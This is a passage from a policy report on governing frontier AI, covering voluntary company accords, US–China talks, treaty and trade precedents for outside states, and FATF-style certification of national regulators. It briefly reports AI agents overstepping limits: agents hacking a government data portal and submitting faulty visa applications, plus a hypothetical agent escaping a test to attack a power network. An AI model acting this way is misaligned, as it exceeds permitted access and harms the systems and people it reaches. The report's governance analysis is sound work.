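| 31 December 2026 | To set up internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a roadmap for technical controls that monitor their models |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum standards for internal controls, and to hold the first meetings of the board committees, which will review compliance with the accord |

Dates make the promises easier to check. By early January, anyone will be able to ask each company who its auditor is. But the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the minimum standards, and neither report mentions a deadline for finishing an audit.

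The government is also considering binding rules. On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it until 1 February 2027, 120 days later, to recommend how to oversee the technology. The companies' second deadline is the day before. Clayton wants the accord's commitments to lead to action and is considering mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). He gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's website during tests between May and August. If companies expect failure to lead to binding rules, they have a stronger reason to keep their commitments than the accord itself gives them.

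### Promises between governments

Governments make similar promises to one another. In November 2023, 28 countries (including the United States and China) and the EU met at Bletchley Park in England. They declared that advanced AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and agreed to work together on the risks. The declaration showed that rival governments could agree on a description of the problem, but it assigned no specific tasks. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final statement of the February 2025 summit in France.

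Even a specific pledge can lose leaders' attention. Tanner and colleagues note that the G7 updated its Hiroshima reporting framework for AI companies in May 2026, but the texts its leaders adopted at Évian in June did not mention it. All 193 members of the United Nations discussed AI governance in Geneva that July. In the consultations beforehand, governments ranked help with building their own capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Many countries have no frontier developer, so a promise about access to AI matters more to their governments than one about testing it.

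The United States and China both have AI developers and face the risks of AI. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

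If an American company's agent escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power company's network, China might mistake this for an attack by the US government. The channel would let American officials explain quickly that it was an accident, but Chinese officials would still have to decide whether to believe them. Records of what the agent did would help, but nothing announced so far obliges either side to share them. This scenario is plausible because OpenAI's agents had already hacked into an Australian government data portal, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

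An analysis in War on the Rocks (2026) treats the agreement as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other, rather than arms control, because it has no verification or enforcement. Such measures have been useful before. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Americans used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. In 1987 the two governments agreed to add permanent centres for reducing nuclear risks, and in 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centres' role to cyber incidents. But governments can easily abandon these arrangements. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under another such agreement, the Vienna Document.

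The next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, was supposed to add some details. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would have come closest to safety assurance, since each government would at least have learned how the other examines its developers.

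Instead, the leaders produced two broad understandings:

- Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not describe them or say when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).
- Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports. The American broadcaster VOA found this in no written statement from the talks.

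The Chinese account is compatible with both but commits China to less. The state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for more communication and coordination on safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Neither leader publicly defined an incident or announced a way to check how the other side tests its models. Three days before they met, the United States tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, including those in data centres abroad, and China objected. A government that suspects the other of trying to hold it back is less likely to show how its best models work. The two presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

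### Do promises become law or delay it?

Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments are a normal stage on the way to regulation. Some companies try a practice, others copy it, and legislators require it once they know it works. Regulators who write rules before anyone has tried them may choose the wrong ones, and bad rules can be hard to remove.

His main example is aviation, where he says airlines' voluntary practices later formed the basis of official rules. This is only partly convincing, because voluntary practice did not have decades to mature first. The US government began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, when commercial airlines were barely established.

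The safety frameworks are a better example. A few developers wrote them voluntarily, the Seoul commitments spread them, and both the EU's Code of Practice and California's law on frontier AI have since adopted the idea. However, European legislators had agreed on the AI Act before the Seoul summit. The companies' practice helped shape the detailed rules, but it was not the reason the EU chose to regulate.

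American federal policy has moved from voluntary commitments to mandatory reporting and back to a voluntary system. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 built on that year's commitments and required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025. On 2 June 2026 he signed an order that created a voluntary review before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) describes. Developers can give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before release, and the order expressly rules out compulsory licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues.

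Voluntary commitments may also delay legislation by giving politicians a reason not to act. Baker Botts reports that the administration presented the accord as "self-policing" while rejecting broad federal legislation. Yet the accord says that turning its steps into law may make sense as the technology develops. The claim that the accord delayed legislation is plausible but unproven, because nobody can observe whether Congress would have acted without it.

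Regulators and courts can also hold companies responsible under existing law. American regulators fined a political consultant $6 million under a 1991 law for robocalls that imitated Biden's voice. Courts can consider common practice when they judge whether a company took reasonable care, so voluntary audits could raise the standard even for companies that made no commitments.

All this takes time, and Wildeford himself doubts there will be enough of it with AI. He also fears that the first serious failure may be too large to learn from. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse there killed 78 people in 1911. If the first AI disaster were global, there might be no chance to legislate afterwards.

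*The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) summarises two proposals from heads of AI companies that address the timing differently, along with Altman's idea of an international forum. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an industry-funded body that would receive frontier models up to 30 days before release. Submission would be voluntary at first and become mandatory once the process had proved robust. He based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American stockbrokers must join by law and that a government agency supervises.

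The voluntary phase would let the testers make mistakes before any company's release depended on their work. But the companies that volunteer are likely to be those that expect to pass. The body might run smoothly for two years without handling a reckless or uncooperative developer, the kind the mandatory phase is meant for. Someone also has to decide when the process has proved robust, and an industry that pays for the body could keep finding reasons to wait. A law could avoid this by setting the start date of the mandatory phase in advance and requiring a legislative vote to postpone it.

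Amodei would start with the mandatory phase. His proposal, modelled on the FAA, would require third parties to test every model above a compute threshold for the dangers of cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The government could block a release and fine a company in proportion to its revenue. This would close the gap in the EU's system that lets a developer put a model on the market before anyone else has examined it.

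It would also make the government rely on tests that cannot certify a system as safe, as the British institute says of its own tests. A strict regulator might block harmless models, and a lenient one might give dangerous models official approval. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson worries that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. That is a reason to look closely at the threshold and the cost of testing, since a small company might struggle to pay for tests that Anthropic could easily afford.

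Amodei's proposal is consistent with his company's decision to drop its promise to pause. Anthropic would accept a limit that also applied to its competitors, but not one they could ignore. Voluntary commitments work reasonably well for things a company can do alone without falling behind, such as publishing a framework or giving evaluators access. A common rule is much more credible for anything that would make the company lose its lead.

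### The five questions

| | 2023 White House commitments | Seoul commitments | White House Accord | US–China dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is promised | Eight practices, many of them vague | A published framework, and no development above intolerable risk | Internal controls, an auditor and a board committee | To talk, and to alert each other to serious incidents |
| Who checks, with what access | Researchers, from public information | Researchers, from the published frameworks | An auditor that works with the company; access not specified | Nobody |
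| What follows from failure | Bad publicity | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, pressure from the government and perhaps an FTC case | Distrust, and possibly the end of the dialogue |
| Who is covered | 16 companies | 20 companies from several countries, including China | Six American companies | Two governments; no company directly |
| What outsiders see | Whatever each company discloses | The frameworks, where companies have published them | The text and deadlines; no duty to publish audits | Official statements |

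## Whether states outside a regime can be held to comparable assurance

A group of states could agree on strict rules for frontier developers while the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based, stayed outside. The members would then want comparable assurance from the outside states, meaning evidence as strong as they require of their own developers, even if it was produced by other means. The members would have no legal right to this evidence, but they could make it a condition of something the outside states want, such as access to members' markets. Earlier regimes show how far this can work.

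### Binding a state and setting conditions

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* covers outside states in Articles 34 to 38. Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state without its consent. A legal commentary, *Article 34 General rule regarding third States*, traces this rule to the sovereignty and independence of states. Article 35 allows an outside state to accept a duty, but only expressly and in writing. For rights, Article 36 presumes consent unless the state indicates otherwise. Article 37 limits how the parties can later change or withdraw what an outside state has accepted.

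Article 38 of the Vienna Convention allows a treaty rule to bind outside states as custom if states generally follow it and believe the law requires them to. The United States, for example, has never ratified the Convention but accepts much of it as custom. No rule on testing AI models is close to that status. Few governments test frontier models, and they have done so for only about three years. The American government calls its own scheme voluntary, which suggests it does not consider testing a legal duty. Even if a testing rule became custom, a state that had consistently objected while it was forming would generally not be bound by it.

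Members of a regime can still decide whom they trade with. They can require outsiders to meet their standards as a condition of access to their markets, although they cannot impose those standards elsewhere. The American and European aviation authorities treat foreign airlines in much this way. An outside state remains free to refuse, but it loses access if it does.

### The ozone treaty's exemption for outsiders

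The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. If members had kept trading freely with non-members, factories could have moved to countries that had not joined. Article 4 therefore required members to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-members starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Members also had to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals.

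Under an exception in paragraph 8 of the same article, members may trade with a non-member if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the treaty's limits and with Article 4 itself, and if it has submitted data to show this. Without the requirement to comply with Article 4, an exempt state could have bought chemicals from other non-members and passed them on. An exempt state had little to gain by staying outside the treaty, because it took on most of a member's burdens but had no vote and, if it was a developing country, received no money from the treaty's fund.

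ECOLEX's *Decision IV/17C* (1992) sets out an early version of the procedure, which gave non-members until 31 March 1993 to declare that they complied and send supporting data. The treaty's Implementation Committee could comment on the data before the parties decided. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/3*, the parties later that year exempted Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey until their next meeting, provided each sent new data by the following March. These states had not yet ratified an amendment that added more chemicals, and the treaty treats a state as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted.

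Victor (1996) reports in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* that the committee considered data from 22 states and accepted 13 as sufficient for an exemption. He also found that the committee had never tried to check whether the figures countries reported were true, although it had the power to, so a state that sent complete but false figures might well have passed.

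The Protocol came into force in 1989 with about 30 parties and now has 198, including every member of the United Nations. Victor thinks the trade threat helps explain why so many joined. Developing countries that joined also got financial help and ten extra years to meet the main limits, so the threat probably does not explain all of the growth. The exemption is a weak precedent for dealing with a powerful state that means to stay outside. Malta, Jordan, Poland and Turkey were already on their way to ratifying, so their cases mainly show that a state can qualify by submitting data while its ratification is pending.

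### Shrimp, turtles and "comparable in effectiveness"

Sea turtles drown in the nets of shrimp trawlers, so American trawlers must fit turtle excluder devices, which are grids with an escape hatch. Under a 1989 law, the United States also banned shrimp from countries that did not protect turtles in a comparable way. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

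In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body, the organisation's highest tribunal, accepted the aim of the law but ruled against the way the United States applied it. American officials had demanded that other countries adopt essentially the same programme as the United States, whatever their local conditions. They had also negotiated seriously over turtle protection with countries in the Americas but not with the four countries that complained.

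The United States kept the law but rewrote its guidelines. A country could now qualify without the devices if it showed that its own programme was comparably effective. Officials had to consider local fishing conditions and other measures the country took, such as protecting nesting beaches. If a country seemed likely to fail to qualify, officials had to explain why, suggest what it could change and consider its reply. Malaysia challenged the ban again and lost in October 2001.

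The new flexibility mattered because the tribunal was checking for arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination. One country might protect turtles with escape hatches in its nets, and another by closing the waters where turtles gather. If both methods worked equally well, a rule that admitted only the first country's shrimp would penalise the second for its choice of method, with no benefit to turtles. A condition of comparable effectiveness avoids this by letting exporters choose a programme that suits their waters.

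The United States still decided which programmes were good enough. It had to keep making serious, good faith efforts to reach an international agreement, but did not have to conclude one. According to IATP, an American institute that studies trade policy, Malaysia called this absurd, because any country could offer talks on its own standards, let the talks fail and impose the standards anyway. Malaysia's concern about the incentive was reasonable, but the country had not applied for certification when the tribunal ruled, so the tribunal had no decision on its programme to examine.

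### A nuclear plant on the EU's border

Belarus has built a nuclear power station at Ostrovets, about 50 kilometres from Vilnius, the capital of Lithuania. Belarus is not in the EU, but in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, it agreed to carry out the same "stress tests" as EU countries. These examine how a plant would cope with earthquakes, floods, loss of power and severe accidents.

Belarus presented its own report in October 2017. The European Nuclear Safety Regulators Group (ENSREG) then sent a team of 17 experts there for five days in March 2018, with observers from the IAEA, Russia and Iran. The team's assessment was "overall positive", but it recommended improvements, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Review finds Belarus NPP complies with EU stress tests*. Belarus turned the recommendations into an action plan, which ENSREG also reviewed. ENSREG's experts sent 93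 questions in July 2020 and visited the site twice in 2021.

Nuclear Engineering International's *ENSREG sees significant progress at Belarus nuclear plant* (2021) reports that by the end of the review in November 2021, Belarus had carried out 17 of ENSREG's 22 recommendations and was working on the other five. The reviewers considered the plant's earthquake design appropriate but found that parts of the fire extinguishing system might not survive the earthquake the plant was designed to withstand. They did not think a fire there would directly endanger the reactor, which can also be cooled without pumps, but they encouraged Belarus to strengthen the system.

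This was stronger assurance than the ozone committee obtained, because the reviewers could question the operator and see the plant. But they could not make Belarus wait, and the first reactor began supplying electricity in November 2020, before they had visited to check the action plan. In February 2021 the European Parliament suggested that the Commission consider demanding a suspension until Belarus had dealt with every recommendation, according to Prime Press' *ENSREG experts admit progress in implementing safety recommendations*. Commercial operation began that June. The Commission called this regrettable, according to Prime Press' *Gosatomnadzor to publish up-to-date information on implementing national action plan*.

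Lithuania also tried a binding treaty. Belarus belongs to the Espoo Convention, which requires states to consult their neighbours about projects that could harm the environment across a border. In February 2019 the parties decided that Belarus had broken the convention in choosing the plant's site. Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2019) objected that they had faulted it for giving insufficient information, although neither the convention nor its committee's rules defined what was sufficient. The parties again found Belarus in breach in December 2023, according to *Parties to the Espoo Convention have unanimously reaffirmed Belarus's violations* (Lithuania's Ministry of Environment, 2023), but the plant kept running.

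Lithuania could still control its own purchases, and it denied the plant's electricity access to its market. The Lithuania Tribune's *Lithuania now has substantial legal arguments to deny access for electricity* (2019) describes the Espoo finding as legal support for that decision. Belarus lost some possible exports, but it could use the electricity at home, and the refusal did nothing to protect Vilnius from an accident.

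### What comparable assurance would require for AI

These cases suggest that an outside state's assurance about its AI developers is comparable if the evidence is as strong as the members' own, someone else can verify that evidence, and a neutral judge decides whether the assurance is equivalent.

Evidence can take different forms and still be equally strong. A regime might require about 3,000 tests without a harmful answer, enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful answers is below one in 1,000. An outside developer that reports no failures in 300 tests would have shown, at the same confidence, only that the rate is below about one in 100.

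The developer might reply that it also has a filter, and that the filter caught all of 30 harmful answers in a separate test. That suggests the filter misses fewer than about 10% of them. If the two safeguards fail independently:

harmful answers that reach users < 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or one in 1,000

If the model and the filter fail independently, the developer has matched the regime's limit with about a tenth of the tests, though with slightly lower confidence because each of the two estimates could be wrong. But the phrasing that tricks the model may also trick the filter. If the filter missed half of the answers this phrasing produced, up to one request in 200 could result in harm. The judge would need to see tests of the model and the filter together before accepting the alternative.

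The table gives an example of evidence that would fall short of each condition and of evidence that would probably meet it.

| Condition | Falls short | Probably meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Equally strong evidence | A company's statement that its model passed | Full results and settings for the version in use, with enough tests to support the claim |
| Access to verify it | A copy of the company's report | Foreign or international evaluators who can repeat the tests and choose new ones |
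| A neutral judge | A ministry in the importing state | A panel on which neither side has a majority, working from criteria published in advance |

Access is the hardest condition for China to meet because it refuses to show outsiders confidential weights and training processes. The Belarus review suggests a partial compromise. Experts from the regime could test a model with their own questions at the developer's premises, with observers from other states present, and leave without a copy of the model. They would learn how the model behaves but much less about how the company trained it.

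An exemption would also have to expire. The ozone treaty's parties asked Poland and Turkey for new figures each year, but an AI exemption should end whenever the developer significantly changes the model, even if that is only a month after it was granted.

None of these precedents has a fully neutral judge. The ozone treaty's members decided on exemptions together, which made it harder for one rival to block them. In the turtle case, the importing state decided, subject to WTO review. Even in good faith, an importing state may find its own methods more convincing because it knows them better.

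Political pressure can also distort decisions about recognition. In 2019 the EU let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse because it wanted progress on a wider treaty with Switzerland, not because of the quality of Swiss regulation. Switzerland responded by barring EU exchanges from trading Swiss shares. If a state could withdraw its recognition of another's AI tests in a quarrel over tariffs, the public could learn little about safety from that recognition.

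### Mutual recognition

Under mutual recognition, two states agree to accept each other's approvals or test results, so a developer goes through one examination instead of two. By contrast, an importing state can make a finding of equivalence, and often withdraw it, without the other state's agreement.

Each regulator has to trust that the other is competent and would act against one of its own country's most important companies. That trust can take a long time to build. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's inspections of medicine factories, but for almost two decades they did not put this into practice. American officials first wanted to examine how each country's inspectorate worked, partly by watching European auditors assess it. They recognised the last of the 28 EU members' inspectorates for human medicines in July 2019.

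A state can also trust another state's assurance too much, as most aviation authorities did when they relied on the American certification of the Boeing 737 MAX. After the crashes, European regulators made their own assessment and then let the aircraft fly again about two months after the Americans did.

Developers may also seek out the most lenient regulator. If ten states accept one another's approvals, a company needs approval from only one, so the least demanding regulator in effect sets the standard for all ten. Members can reduce this risk by reviewing one another's regulators and keeping the right to reject a particular approval, though each rejection loses some of the time that mutual recognition saves.

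Neither the EU nor the United States requires approval before a frontier model is released, so governments have few approvals to recognise. They could start by accepting one another's test results. The AI institutes' joint exercises are useful preparation for this, but China is not in their network.

### When the strongest developers are outside

The ozone treaty put pressure on countries outside it partly because the main producers of CFCs were members. A non-member that wanted the chemicals had to buy them from members or build its own factories. The likely members of a strict AI regime are mostly customers for AI models made elsewhere. If they refuse a leading American model, their own companies have to use a weaker one.

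Chatham House attributes the EU's shift from safety towards competitiveness partly to fear of an American backlash. It also finds that middle powers are less willing to pursue strict rules because they worry about access to frontier technology, and that many developing countries put access to infrastructure and computing power first. These governments have good reason to worry, since a state that provides the models, chips and cloud services can set its own conditions.

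Customer countries have more influence over a developer if they accept the same evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer makes a profit of €30 million a year in each of four countries, and that producing the evidence one country demands costs €50 million a year. If each country demands different evidence, the developer would do better to leave all four than to comply. If they all accept the same evidence, it can spend €50 million to keep €120 million, so it has a reason to stay.

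A coalition may break up if a developer's home government threatens tariffs against each member separately. The member with the most exports at risk would be the first to consider exempting the developer. The members could promise to share the cost of retaliation, but a government under pressure might not believe the others would pay.

### Trade law for an online service

The turtle case concerned goods, but access to a model over the internet is probably a service. The WTO's agreement on services lets each member choose which markets to open and on what terms. Most members made these choices in the 1990s, so it is often unclear how they apply to AI models. The agreement has exceptions for public order and for human life and health, but a state relying on them must still avoid arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination.

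In 2005 the Appellate Body applied these rules to a complaint by Antigua and Barbuda that the United States kept out foreign online betting sites. It accepted that the American laws served to protect public morals, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them equally to American companies that took online bets on horse races. A state that demanded full access to Chinese models but accepted American developers' own reports could face a similar complaint. It would need to ask for equally strong evidence from Chinese and American developers, and from its own.

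Winning did little for Antigua, because the United States left its restrictions in place and WTO arbitrators allowed Antigua to retaliate by only $21 million a year. Enforcement has weakened further since then, because the United States has blocked new appointments to the Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. A state that loses a case can now often stall it by appealing. Trade law therefore restrains governments that want to comply more than it protects small states from large ones. Members of an AI regime might break trade law without penalty, but they would then find it harder to claim that their conditions were about safety.

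### Models that never reach the border

Import restrictions are harder to enforce on AI models than on physical goods such as shrimp, because a model can be downloaded without passing through customs. Even physical goods are hard to restrict when inspection can't reveal how they were made. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision V/17*, the ozone treaty's members considered restricting goods made with the banned chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, and decided that this was not feasible. Victor reports that American customs officers found false import papers that passed off new chemicals as recycled ones. An accounting program built with an uninspected AI model would raise the same difficulty, since a buyer might find no trace of the model in it.

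Members can still regulate companies on their own territory. A French cloud firm that offers a Chinese open-weight model has offices and bank accounts in France, so the government could require it to test the model before offering it. Because the weights are available, testers could obtain strong evidence about the model itself, but not about how the developer handles its next one. The rule also wouldn't affect a criminal who runs a private copy.

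A model that a developer uses only internally never enters a foreign market. The turtle case suggests one way a foreign state might still influence how such a model is controlled. The American condition concerned how foreign fleets caught shrimp, even though shrimp from a net that drowned turtles looks the same as any other. By analogy, a state could make the sale of a company's public model depend on evidence about how the company controls its internal models. The company might respond that the public product is safe and that its research is not the importing state's concern. The importing state could answer that an agent escaping from that research might attack computers on its territory.

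This would work only on developers that want the sale. A military laboratory, or a company that makes enough money at home, could do without it, just as Belarus could run its reactors without Lithuanian customers. Members might then withhold chips or the machines that make them, much as the ozone treaty discourages exports of technology for producing the banned chemicals. But the United States controls much of that supply chain, so other states could hardly use it against American developers.

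Two rivals might also exchange assurance because each wants it from the other. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, considers how the two countries could do this. Wagman used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that lists states with weak controls on money laundering. She proposes that the two governments agree on early warning signs and on which work should slow down or stop when those signs appear. Such signs include a sharp rise in chip use or in the share of AI research that AI does by itself.

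Many of these signs appear inside a developer before it has anything to sell, when market access gives outsiders the least influence. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating easy enough to detect, and damaging enough to the cheater, that both sides prefer to comply. The United States and China would each have to allow the same checks on its own territory that it wants to make on the other's.

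## Certifying states instead of developers

Under jurisdictional certification, an international body judges whether each state regulates its AI developers adequately, and other states use that judgment to decide what to trade with it. The approach relies on the possibility that a government that refuses to let foreign inspectors into its AI companies might still let them read its laws and question its regulator. ICAO audits aviation authorities in much the same way.

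### The 2023 proposal

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would write minimum standards and certify the states that meet them. To be certified, a state would need a law that adopts the standards and a regulator able to enforce it. The proposal covers only civilian AI, so a state could be certified regardless of what its military was building.

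The standards could require three kinds of licence, for which Trager and colleagues suggest some example thresholds:

- A licence for each model trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would tell the regulator in advance which data and hardware it planned to use, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks.
- A licence for each company that trains models above a certain amount of compute. The company would have to show that its systems are secure and that it has kept the rules so far.
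- A licence for each data centre with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The operator could not rent computing power to an unlicensed developer and would have to report customers who train frontier models.

The data centre licence helps enforce the other two, because a developer that tried to avoid its own licence would still need a data centre's chips.

Members would refuse AI products whose supply chains include uncertified states, and could also stop exporting chips and models to those states. Punishing another state usually costs money, so each government would rather leave it to the others. To counter this, a stricter version would let a state keep its certificate only if its own law contained these restrictions. A government that kept trading with an uncertified partner would then risk losing its own certificate.

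Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the stricter version could unravel if an important market left. In an invented example, a member sells €10 billion of AI products a year to other members and gives up €2 billion in possible sales to uncertified states to protect that trade. If a member that buys €7 billion of those exports then leaves, the exporter can sell €3 billion a year by staying or €9 billion by leaving. It now has a strong reason to leave too, and its departure would give the next member an even stronger reason.

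Because national regulators would examine the developers, the international body would not need to see model weights or training methods. A small state without a capable regulator could ask the body to monitor companies on its behalf. Setting the standards would still require some knowledge of frontier AI development. If a company found a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the compute, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²³ FLOP, but telling the body why might reveal the discovery to rivals. Trager and colleagues suggest confidential briefings, like those the IAEA receives from intelligence services. A state could also recommend a new threshold without explaining it, but others would then have less reason to accept it.

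### The 2026 version

Trager (2026) returned to the idea in *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December. He currently sees little hope of a binding treaty on the pace of AI development, and proposes a standards body that governments could create through a declaration at a summit or ministerial meeting. He thinks governments could build it within months.

Suitable occasions may arise in 2027. British Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20, and he hopes for a global agreement, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). An AI summit in Geneva will follow in June.

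The body's standards might ban the release of models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure. They might also require states to mandate outside safety assessments, and to allow AI to develop its own successors only under strict supervision and if people can stop the process. Members would publish the standards and write them into national law. Trager argues that inspectors would not have to visit California to learn whether the United States requires companies to report incidents, because American laws and executive orders are public.

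Reading a law shows only that it exists. For evidence of what developers actually do, Trager would use data from the companies that supply their computing power, along with agreements under which leading developers share information directly. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but its cloud provider's records show that it used 20,000 chips for 30 days, each performing about 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second:

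20,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The chips did four times as much work as the developer declared. The undeclared work may have gone on experiments and failed runs, or on a larger model that the developer did not report, so the regulator would know to ask which. The records would not show whether anyone had tested the model properly. They are also weaker evidence about Google and xAI, because these companies run their own large data centres and would in effect be reporting on themselves.

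### The Financial Action Task Force

Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. It has since grown from 16 members to 40, including the United States and China, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to apply its standards. It can also act quickly. It adopted rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the 11 September 2001 attacks.

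FATF's 40 Recommendations for governments include making money laundering a crime, requiring banks to identify their customers and ensuring that officials can find out who really owns a company. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other countries examine a country's laws and visit it to interview officials and bankers, but they don't inspect the banks.

The evaluators rate how far the country's law and institutions meet each recommendation, and separately rate how effective the country is on 11 outcomes. If a country's law made banks report suspicious payments but the police never opened the reports, the country could do well on the first rating and badly on the second. The current round of evaluations puts more weight on results, according to FATF (2025).

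FATF has two lists for countries with serious weaknesses:

- A country on FATF's *grey list* (2026) has committed itself to fixing its weaknesses by agreed deadlines, and FATF monitors its progress.
- The black list contains Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to apply countermeasures to Iran and North Korea, and closer checks to Myanmar.

The National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) explains that American banks' legal duties come from American law, and that grey-listing alone does not require closer checks on every customer linked to a country. Banks often do more than the law requires. A bank that mishandles a risky customer can face fines of billions of dollars and lose the relationships it needs to make dollar payments, so Trager says many leave black-listed countries. Grey-listed countries face higher costs and less investment.

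Monaco recently went through this process. It had been on the grey list since June 2024 (NEWS.MC, *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?*, 2026). FATF removed it in October 2026, after Monaco had completed its action plan and evaluators had visited (The Tribune, *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats*, 2026). At the same meeting, FATF warned Vietnam that it was moving too slowly.

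### What listing achieves

The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that countries listed by FATF brought their laws on terrorist financing into line with its standards faster than comparable unlisted countries. She attributes much of this to pressure from banks and investors.

The evidence on capital flows is less consistent. In a 2021 International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP, or $3.8 billion for a $50 billion economy. But listed countries often have other problems that deter investors, and a statistical model can't fully separate the effects of those problems from the effect of listing. Balakina, D'Andrea and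 Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect of FATF's black list on capital flows.

Better laws have not reliably produced better results. In a 2022 review of 120 countries and territories, FATF found that 52% had the laws needed to find out who owns companies, but only 9% were effective at preventing the misuse of companies.

*Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, tested the same rules directly. The three posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in well-known tax havens were stricter than firms in rich countries such as the United States, so an evaluator who relied on a country's reputation would have misjudged which countries' firms followed the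 rules.

Poor countries have the most trouble meeting the standards. The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List* reports that evaluators gave low effectiveness ratings to 84% of the outcomes they assessed in the least developed countries. If banks then withdraw from a country, migrants may find it harder to send money home and charities may be unable to pay their staff, though neither group caused the country's failings. FATF now gives the poorest countries more time before it considers listing them, and in October 2026 it agreed to introduce assessments tailored to countries with little capacity.

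An AI regime could do similar harm. A poor country with no frontier developer might fail certification because it had no regulator, and its hospitals and universities could then lose access to cloud services they used safely. Help from the international body would reduce this problem if it came before the restrictions. The body could also exempt states where nobody trains frontier models, as long as they did not let foreign developers use their data centres to avoid the rules.

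Wagman, who helped design FATF's standards, argued in Fortune (2026) that the system is "far from perfect" but changed behaviour on a large scale without a treaty. The evidence supports her claim for the laws governments pass, but is weaker for the conduct of banks and company agents. For AI, the equivalent question is how developers behave.

### One state's path through the system

Suppose Marenia, a fictional country with one frontier developer and three large data centres, joins an AI regime of this kind. Its parliament has copied the standards into law, so a review of its statutes will find nothing wrong.

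Evaluators from other countries then visit the regulator and ask for its files. They learn that it has six engineers, has approved every licence within a week and has never repeated one of the developer's tests. They rate the law as adequate and its effectiveness as low. The visit gives other states their first real evidence, because the evaluators do similar work at home and know what a serious licence review looks like. But the evaluators have learned nothing directly about the developer, which may be careful or reckless.

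Marenia gets a year to improve, does little and goes on the list. Members stop sending it new chips. The developer had planned to expand, so it presses the government to pay for a better regulator. The regulator hires 40 engineers. They retest the developer's two latest models and delay the release of one until it has better safeguards. The evaluators return, study both cases and recommend removing Marenia from the list, 28 months after it went on.

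The delayed release is the best evidence available to the evaluators because a government can easily copy another country's law, but here the regulator acted against one of the country's most important companies. Still, the evaluators know about the case only from the regulator's files, and a government that wanted to protect its developer could arrange a short, harmless delay for them to find.

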